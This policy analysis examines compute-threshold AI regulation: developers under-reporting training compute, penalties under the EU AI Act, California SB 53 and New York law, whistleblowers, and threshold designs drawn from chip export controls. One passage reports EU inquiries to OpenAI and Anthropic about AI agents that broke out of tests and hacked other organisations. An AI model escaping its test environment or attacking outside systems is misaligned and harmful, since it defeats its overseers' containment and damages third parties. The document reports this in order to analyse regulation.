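The margin of error should excuse honest mistakes but not the deliberate choice of a low estimate. To help enforce this, the signatory can attest that the figure is the developer's central estimate, as likely to be too low as too high. An executive who has seen an estimate of 1.25 × 10^25 and signs for 9.8 × 10^24 has then made a false statement, even though the number is within the margin. Officials could make this easier to prove by requiring developers to choose their estimation method before training starts and to list every estimate they make afterwards.

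Audits could also show, over time, whether a developer's estimates are consistently too low. Honest central estimates should be too low about half of the time, so the chance that five independent ones in a row are all too low is about 3%. But a developer that releases two large models a year would take two and a half years to produce five estimates, and a mistaken formula could cause the same pattern without any dishonesty.

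A guard band works faster because it reduces what a developer can gain from reporting a low figure. If officials act on any report above 8.4 × 10^24, a developer can use the margin to escape the duties only if its true total is below about 1.09 × 10^25, instead of 1.3 × 10^25. Some developers just above the threshold would still escape the duties, but their models are the least important to cover.

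### How current law compares

The European system is the closest to this scale. Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the Commission can fine a provider of a general-purpose model only if the provider acted intentionally or negligently, so a careful developer with a wrong estimate should not be fined. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the Commission must consider how serious the violation was and how long it lasted. The Commission can also evaluate a model itself or order its recall. But the maximum fine is the same for carelessness and lying, and the Act sets no fixed reduction for developers that correct their own figures.

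The Commission has had the power to fine these providers since 2 August 2026. Its AI Office sent the first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October the Commission sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that had broken out of tests and hacked other organisations. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission was still assessing the replies on 6 December. Formal investigations might open that month or in January.

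Those investigations would concern safety failures, not compute totals. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. Developers therefore still have no example of how the Commission would treat a wrong estimate, so they have to guess both p and F.

American state law is much weaker. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) caps penalties at $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue. A company with annual revenue of $10 billion takes in $1 million in less than an hour. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* (2026) gives New York's maximum as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

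California cut its maximum fine from $10 million late in the bill's passage, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, and New York cut its maximums from $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster. A single $10 million fine would have deterred the developer in the example if it thought it had a more than 50% chance of being caught.

SB 53's good-faith exemption covers false statements but not missing documents. A large developer that honestly miscounts its compute and therefore publishes no safety framework has no express defence, although the penalty depends on the severity of the violation. A developer that deliberately miscounts breaks the same duties, and commits no additional violation unless a court decides that the ban on false statements covers compute totals. Companies with revenue of $500 million or less face no fines under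 SB 53, even for false statements that it forbids.

New York's new oversight office can impose a separate penalty on large developers that submit false information in their disclosure statements, according to the New York State Senate. If the office required those statements to include training compute, a false total would be punishable by itself. A developer that files nothing faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, far less than the $5 million it might save.

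### Whistleblowers and auditors

When fines are low, the chance of detection matters more, and employees can raise it by reporting violations, at lower cost than most inspections. If whistleblower protections raised the chance of detection from 2% to 20%, the fine needed to offset a $5 million gain would fall from $250 million to $25 million.

SB 53 bans retaliation against employees who report violations of the law, and large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. But these protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The protections may therefore not cover an engineer on the computing cluster who knows that a compute total omits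 a training stage.

Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises late amendments that narrowed who qualifies for protection, including one that removed contractors. The engineer still has some protection, because SB 53 preserves California's general whistleblower law, which covers employees who report suspected violations to the authorities. In Europe, the AI Office has launched its own whistleblower tool, according to Mätzler.

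California has also begun to regulate the people who would check developers' statements, through two laws that Governor Newsom signed in 2026. He describes SB 813 as a framework for independent verification organisations that can assess AI models for safety and risk. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors who assess compliance with state law, and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. Newsom has ordered state agencies to speed up work on both.

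The two laws could supply qualified people to check an attestation, but a register alone does not change who chooses and pays the auditor. Changing that made a large difference in Gujarat. SB 53 also does not require developers to hire an auditor, because legislators removed a plan for independent audits starting in 2030. If the legislature makes independent testing mandatory for all AI companies, as the governor's office proposed in November, auditors could also check developers that say they are below 10^26 operations.

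## Can rules be written so that they need less accuracy?

Under the AI Act, a 2% increase in a model's training compute, from 9.9 × 10^24 to 1.01 × 10^25 FLOP, takes its provider from none of the systemic-risk duties to all of them. Errors matter most near a cliff like this, and developers there gain most from a slightly lower figure, as Spanish firms gained from reporting revenue just under €6 million.

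Lawmakers can demand more accurate figures near the cliff. They can also write the rule so that a wrong figure there matters less.

### Chips built to fit under a limit

US limits on chip exports show how companies respond to a hard cutoff even when everyone can measure the number accurately. In October 2022, the United States restricted exports to China of chips that reached limits on both processing performance and interconnect speed, the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia's A100 was exactly at the interconnect limit of 600 gigabytes per second. HotHardware's *NVIDIA's A800 Data Center GPU Sidesteps US Ban On Chip Exports* reports that Nvidia then offered Chinese customers the A800, which was almost the same chip with its interconnect speed reduced to 400 gigabytes per second.

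The performance limit was a score of 4,800, calculated by multiplying a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. The A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its score is 4,992. The rule allowed the A800 to have the same score because its interconnect was slower.

A year later, the US export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, closed this gap. Its *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) announced that the agency would drop the interconnect test and restrict any chip that exceeded either the performance limit or a new limit on performance density, which takes the chip's size into account. According to Export Compliance Daily, officials said the density limit would cover the A800 and the similar H800.

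Nvidia redesigned its products again. Its RTX 4090 gaming card exceeded the performance limit by 10%, according to Jon Peddie Research. For China, Nvidia made the RTX 4090D, which has the same clock speeds but 456 of the cores that do most AI arithmetic instead of 512 (HotHardware's *NVIDIA's Cut-Down GeForce RTX 4090D For China Is Now Official*). These figures imply a performance score of about 4,700, which is 2% below the limit. SemiAnalysis, which covers the chip industry, described three other Nvidia chips for China as "perfectly straddling the line".

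Nvidia was still designing cards to the US limits in August 2025, when it introduced the RTX 5090D V2. Sales have since faced obstacles besides US limits. China stopped granting import permits for that card in May 2026, according to The Next Web's *China blocks NVIDIA's RTX 5090D V2 imports*. By November, Nvidia had stopped selling AI chips to China even though it had US approval (Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval*, 2026).

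None of these redesigns required a false figure, so better measurement would not have prevented them. The 4090D lost about a tenth of its computing speed, which is roughly what a performance limit is meant to achieve, but the A800 lost none because the 2022 rule let Nvidia comply by cutting something else.

An AI developer can also plan a model to fit under a threshold, but less precisely than a chip designer, who can count cores. If the developer's compute forecasts had 30% noise, it would have to aim for about 8 × 10^24 FLOP to be 95% sure of staying below 10^25, unless it monitored the run and was ready to stop it early.

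### A low line for notification, a high line for duties

The 2023 chip rules made the change in requirements at their limit less abrupt. Before exporting certain chips just below the limit, a company had to notify the government, which then had 25 days to decide whether to require a licence.

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler similarly argue in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation* (2024) that a crude measure should trigger only duties that are provisional and cheap to meet, and that stricter duties need a higher threshold. One of their examples is ecological risk assessment in the United States, where officials first check whether a contaminant's concentration passes a set level and carry out a thorough assessment only if it does.

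Suppose a developer reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP with a 30% margin of error, so the true total is probably between 6.3 × 10^24 and 1.17 × 10^25. One version of the law has a single threshold at 10^25 FLOP. Another requires notification above 3 × 10^24 and imposes the full duties above 10^25. The table shows the chance that each decision is wrong, if models are spread evenly around the thresholds.

| Decision based on the reported 9 × 10^24 | Wrong with 30% noise | Wrong with threefold noise |
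|---|---|---|
| Single line: no duties | 22% | 44% |
| Two lines: developer must notify | almost 0 | 5% |
| Two lines: no full duties | 22% | 44% |

The error hardly affects the notification decision, because the reported figure is three times the notification line. It affects the decision about full duties as much as before, but under the two-line version officials have the developer's figure and method and can ask for a more careful measurement. Developers far from 10^25 can rely on rough estimates.

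A second line also makes it harder to avoid attention by reporting a false figure. If the only line is at 10^25, a developer whose true total is 1.8 × 10^25 can stay below it by reporting slightly more than half that total. To stay below the notification line as well, it must report less than a sixth of the total. A check against an outside estimate accurate to within a factor of three would flag a report that low about 75% of the time, compared with 17% for a report of half the true total.

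Using two lines adds paperwork. With 50 models per factor of ten in compute, about 26 would fall between the lines. At $50,000 per notification, the total would be $1.3 million, about a quarter of the $5 million assumed earlier for one developer's full duties. Some models near 3 × 10^24 would also be misclassified, but each mistake would lead only to an unnecessary or missing notification.

Legislators have considered this kind of structure. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes a 2024 US proposal, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have required developers of lower-compute models to register them in advance and run benchmarks, and developers of higher-compute models to submit a safety plan and obtain a permit.

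### Duties that grow in steps

A law could divide the duties further. Instead of imposing duties that cost $5 million at one threshold, it might add $1 million of duties at each of five thresholds, perhaps starting with documentation and ending with an independent audit. An error or false report that put a developer just below one threshold would then save it only $1 million, so a much smaller fine could deter it from lying.

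However, adding steps does not reduce the total effect of noise. With 50 models per factor of ten and 30% noise, a single line misses about one model. Five lines would produce about five misses, each covering a fifth of the duties. The same amount of required work goes undone, but the omissions are spread over more developers, which is fairer and makes it less likely that a model escapes all scrutiny.

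At the extreme, duties could rise smoothly with compute, as the cost of carbon allowances rises with each tonne emitted. A small error could then no longer cause a large change in duties, but every error would change somebody's duties, including errors for models that are now so far from a threshold that nobody needs to measure them precisely. Some duties are also hard to divide. A regulator can charge a fee in proportion to compute or require more test questions for larger models, but it can't usefully require part of an incident report.

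### Letting developers and officials correct the result

An error in the compute total is less decisive under the AI Act because providers can try to rebut its presumption about models above 10^25 FLOP. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP but mistakenly reports 1.1 × 10^25. Even if nobody finds the mistake, the developer can argue that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The European Commission will consider how far the total exceeds the threshold, so this argument should be easiest to make for models just above it.

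The provider's arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question, which is hard to do when capability tests have large error bars. The comparison with other models also changes over time, because the Commission does not treat "the most advanced models" as a fixed level of ability. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the provider must notify the Commission again when the facts behind the decision change substantially.

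Rebuttal corrects only one kind of mistake. A developer whose model is wrongly recorded as below the threshold has no duties to contest.

The Commission can designate those models on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The criteria include the number of parameters, the training data and the number of users. If the Commission suspects that a model reported at 9 × 10^24 really took 1.05 × 10^25, it could designate the model for its capabilities or impact without establishing how much compute it used.

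The training compute total would still affect when the duties began. If the model was below 10^25, the duties start when the Commission informs the provider of its decision. If the model was above the threshold and the provider failed to notify, the duties apply from when the model met the legal condition, and the provider may face a fine. Designation therefore reduces the accuracy needed to supervise the model in future, but not the accuracy needed to punish past conduct.

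It also requires officials to find the model and show that it is comparable to the most advanced ones. A notification line would help them find the model. A designated provider can ask for reassessment after six months if it has new reasons, and again six months after each refusal.

Rules could also let developers opt in before they reach the threshold. Many countries let businesses register for value-added tax before their sales reach the compulsory level, and some businesses do so to reclaim tax on their purchases. An AI developer near the threshold could accept the full duties in return for protection from fines if its estimate proved too low.

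The developer at 9 × 10^24 has a 22% chance of being above the line. Paying $5 million for this protection makes financial sense only if the penalty it would expect for being wrongly exempt, after allowing for the chance of escaping detection, is more than about $23 million. California's fines are usually far too small for that, and EU law should spare careful developers anyway, so developers would need another reason to enter early, such as a certificate that customers value. Early entry could spare honest developers near the threshold the need to measure precisely, but developers that hide their totals are unlikely to volunteer.

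### A line that moves with the largest model

All these designs can use fixed thresholds, which more and more models will exceed. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models will do so. They projected the total compute available for AI, assumed that 30% to 40% of it would go to training released models, and divided that share among models of different sizes according to the pattern from 2017 to 2023. The ranges in the table are 90% intervals.

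| Models counted | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP, all released by the end of the year | 51 to 119, median 77 | 103 to 306, median 165 |
| Above 10^26 FLOP, all released by the end of the year | 12 to 38, median 24 | 45 to 148, median 81 |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest run, released that year | 6 to 29, median 15 | 7 to 35, median 15 |

The median forecasts for 2026 put 53 models between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, close to the 50 per factor of ten used in the examples here. For 2028 they put 84 in that range. If every developer reported only half its compute in 2028, a threshold at 10^25 would miss about 25 of them.

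The forecasts are uncertain and more than a year old. When Kumar and Manning checked their method against the model counts for 2020 to 2023, every count fell within their intervals, but this was an easy test because they had fitted the method to data that included those years. They warn that their database leaves out some models, which makes the medians more likely to be too low. For the higher line, McCandlish's statement about this year's Claude models suggests that the forecast may instead be too high. The totals also include models that the European or American laws may not cover, such as those available only in China.

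A relative line would avoid most of this growth. In one version that Kumar and Manning describe, a regulator would set the line every three months at a tenth of the largest training run so far. They expect 6 to 35 new models a year to qualify from 2025 to 2028, with a median of 14 to 16, so the regulator's workload would stay fairly stable. But a model from a developer far enough behind the leader would be exempt, even if it had the same abilities as an earlier model that the rule covered. Kumar and Manning say the choice between a fixed and a relative line depends partly on whether the danger comes from the absolute amount of compute or from being close to the frontier.

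A relative threshold creates a new measurement problem, because a developer can't tell whether it is covered without knowing the largest total in the industry, and rivals rarely publish their totals. If a developer knows its own total to within 30% but the leader's only to within a factor of three, its classification is about as uncertain as if its own figure could be off by a factor of three.

An error in the leader's figure is also worse than an error in any other model's figure, because it moves the line for everyone. Suppose 15 models are spread across each factor of ten. If the leader reports half its true total, the line falls by half and the rule wrongly covers four or five smaller models. If it reports twice its true total, the line doubles and the rule misses four or five models it should cover. The leader is covered in either case, so it could use a false or selective figure to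 change its competitors' duties without changing its own.

To reduce this problem, a regulator could collect totals confidentially, audit the largest one and publish only the line. Developers would then need to know only their own totals. But anyone could multiply the published line by ten to find the leader's total, which the leader may consider a trade secret. Rounding the line to one of a few values, such as 1, 2 or 5 times a power of ten, would hide the exact total but make the line less precise.

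Developers would find planning easier than it might seem. The largest run so far can't shrink, so a model below the line today should stay below it unless the regulator revises the figure for the largest run downward or the developer trains the model further.

*The Role of Compute Thresholds* describes another kind of moving threshold, based on "effective compute", which would adjust compute totals for better algorithms, much as economists adjust prices for inflation. This could keep the threshold closer to a fixed level of capability, but researchers have not agreed on how to measure algorithmic efficiency. Officials would replace a number that developers can calculate from their records with one that depends on the choice of benchmark.

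### Do extra layers create too much burden and discretion?

Critics of layered rules can again point to chip export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) summarises comments on the 2022 limits. One commenter said that only a small group of experts could fully understand them and other companies might "over-comply" by refusing lawful sales. Another said the rules affected tens of millions of components and other items that each needed analysis or special handling. A third argued that simpler controls would work better.

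The agency denied that only a handful of experts could understand the rules, but it simplified the performance calculation and added guidance on warning signs.

In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) added a middle category for chips with a performance score below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. If an application to export these chips to China meets certain conditions, officials now consider it case by case instead of presuming that they will refuse it. The law firm ArentFox Schiff warned in *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* that the change added compliance burdens and risks for companies that must certify that they meet the conditions.

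Case-by-case decisions are also harder to predict than a numerical threshold. Officials could treat similar companies differently or give in to lobbying, and developers can't plan around a power that officials may or may not use. Low thresholds also take up more of officials' time as more models exceed them. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds*, only two models exceeded 10^23 FLOP in 2017, but more than 200 did by the time the article was written.

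The objection about burden is weaker for AI than for chips, because a regulator would deal with dozens of developers rather than millions of components. A developer near 10^25 FLOP must already estimate its compute to know whether the law applies, so notifying the regulator mostly means sending in that estimate. The objection is stronger against a long series of steps, because each step needs its own definition and creates new borderline cases.

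A sharp line also leaves discretion, much of it to the developer, which chooses the estimation method and decides how to treat doubtful activities. European law limits the Commission's discretion more explicitly. The Commission must give reasons when it accepts or rejects a provider's arguments, and it must show the provider a draft before rejecting them. These safeguards make decisions fairer but slower, and they still depend on staff who can judge what a model can do. A regulator without such staff could apply a notification line and a higher line for full duties, but it would struggle to use rebuttal or designation well.
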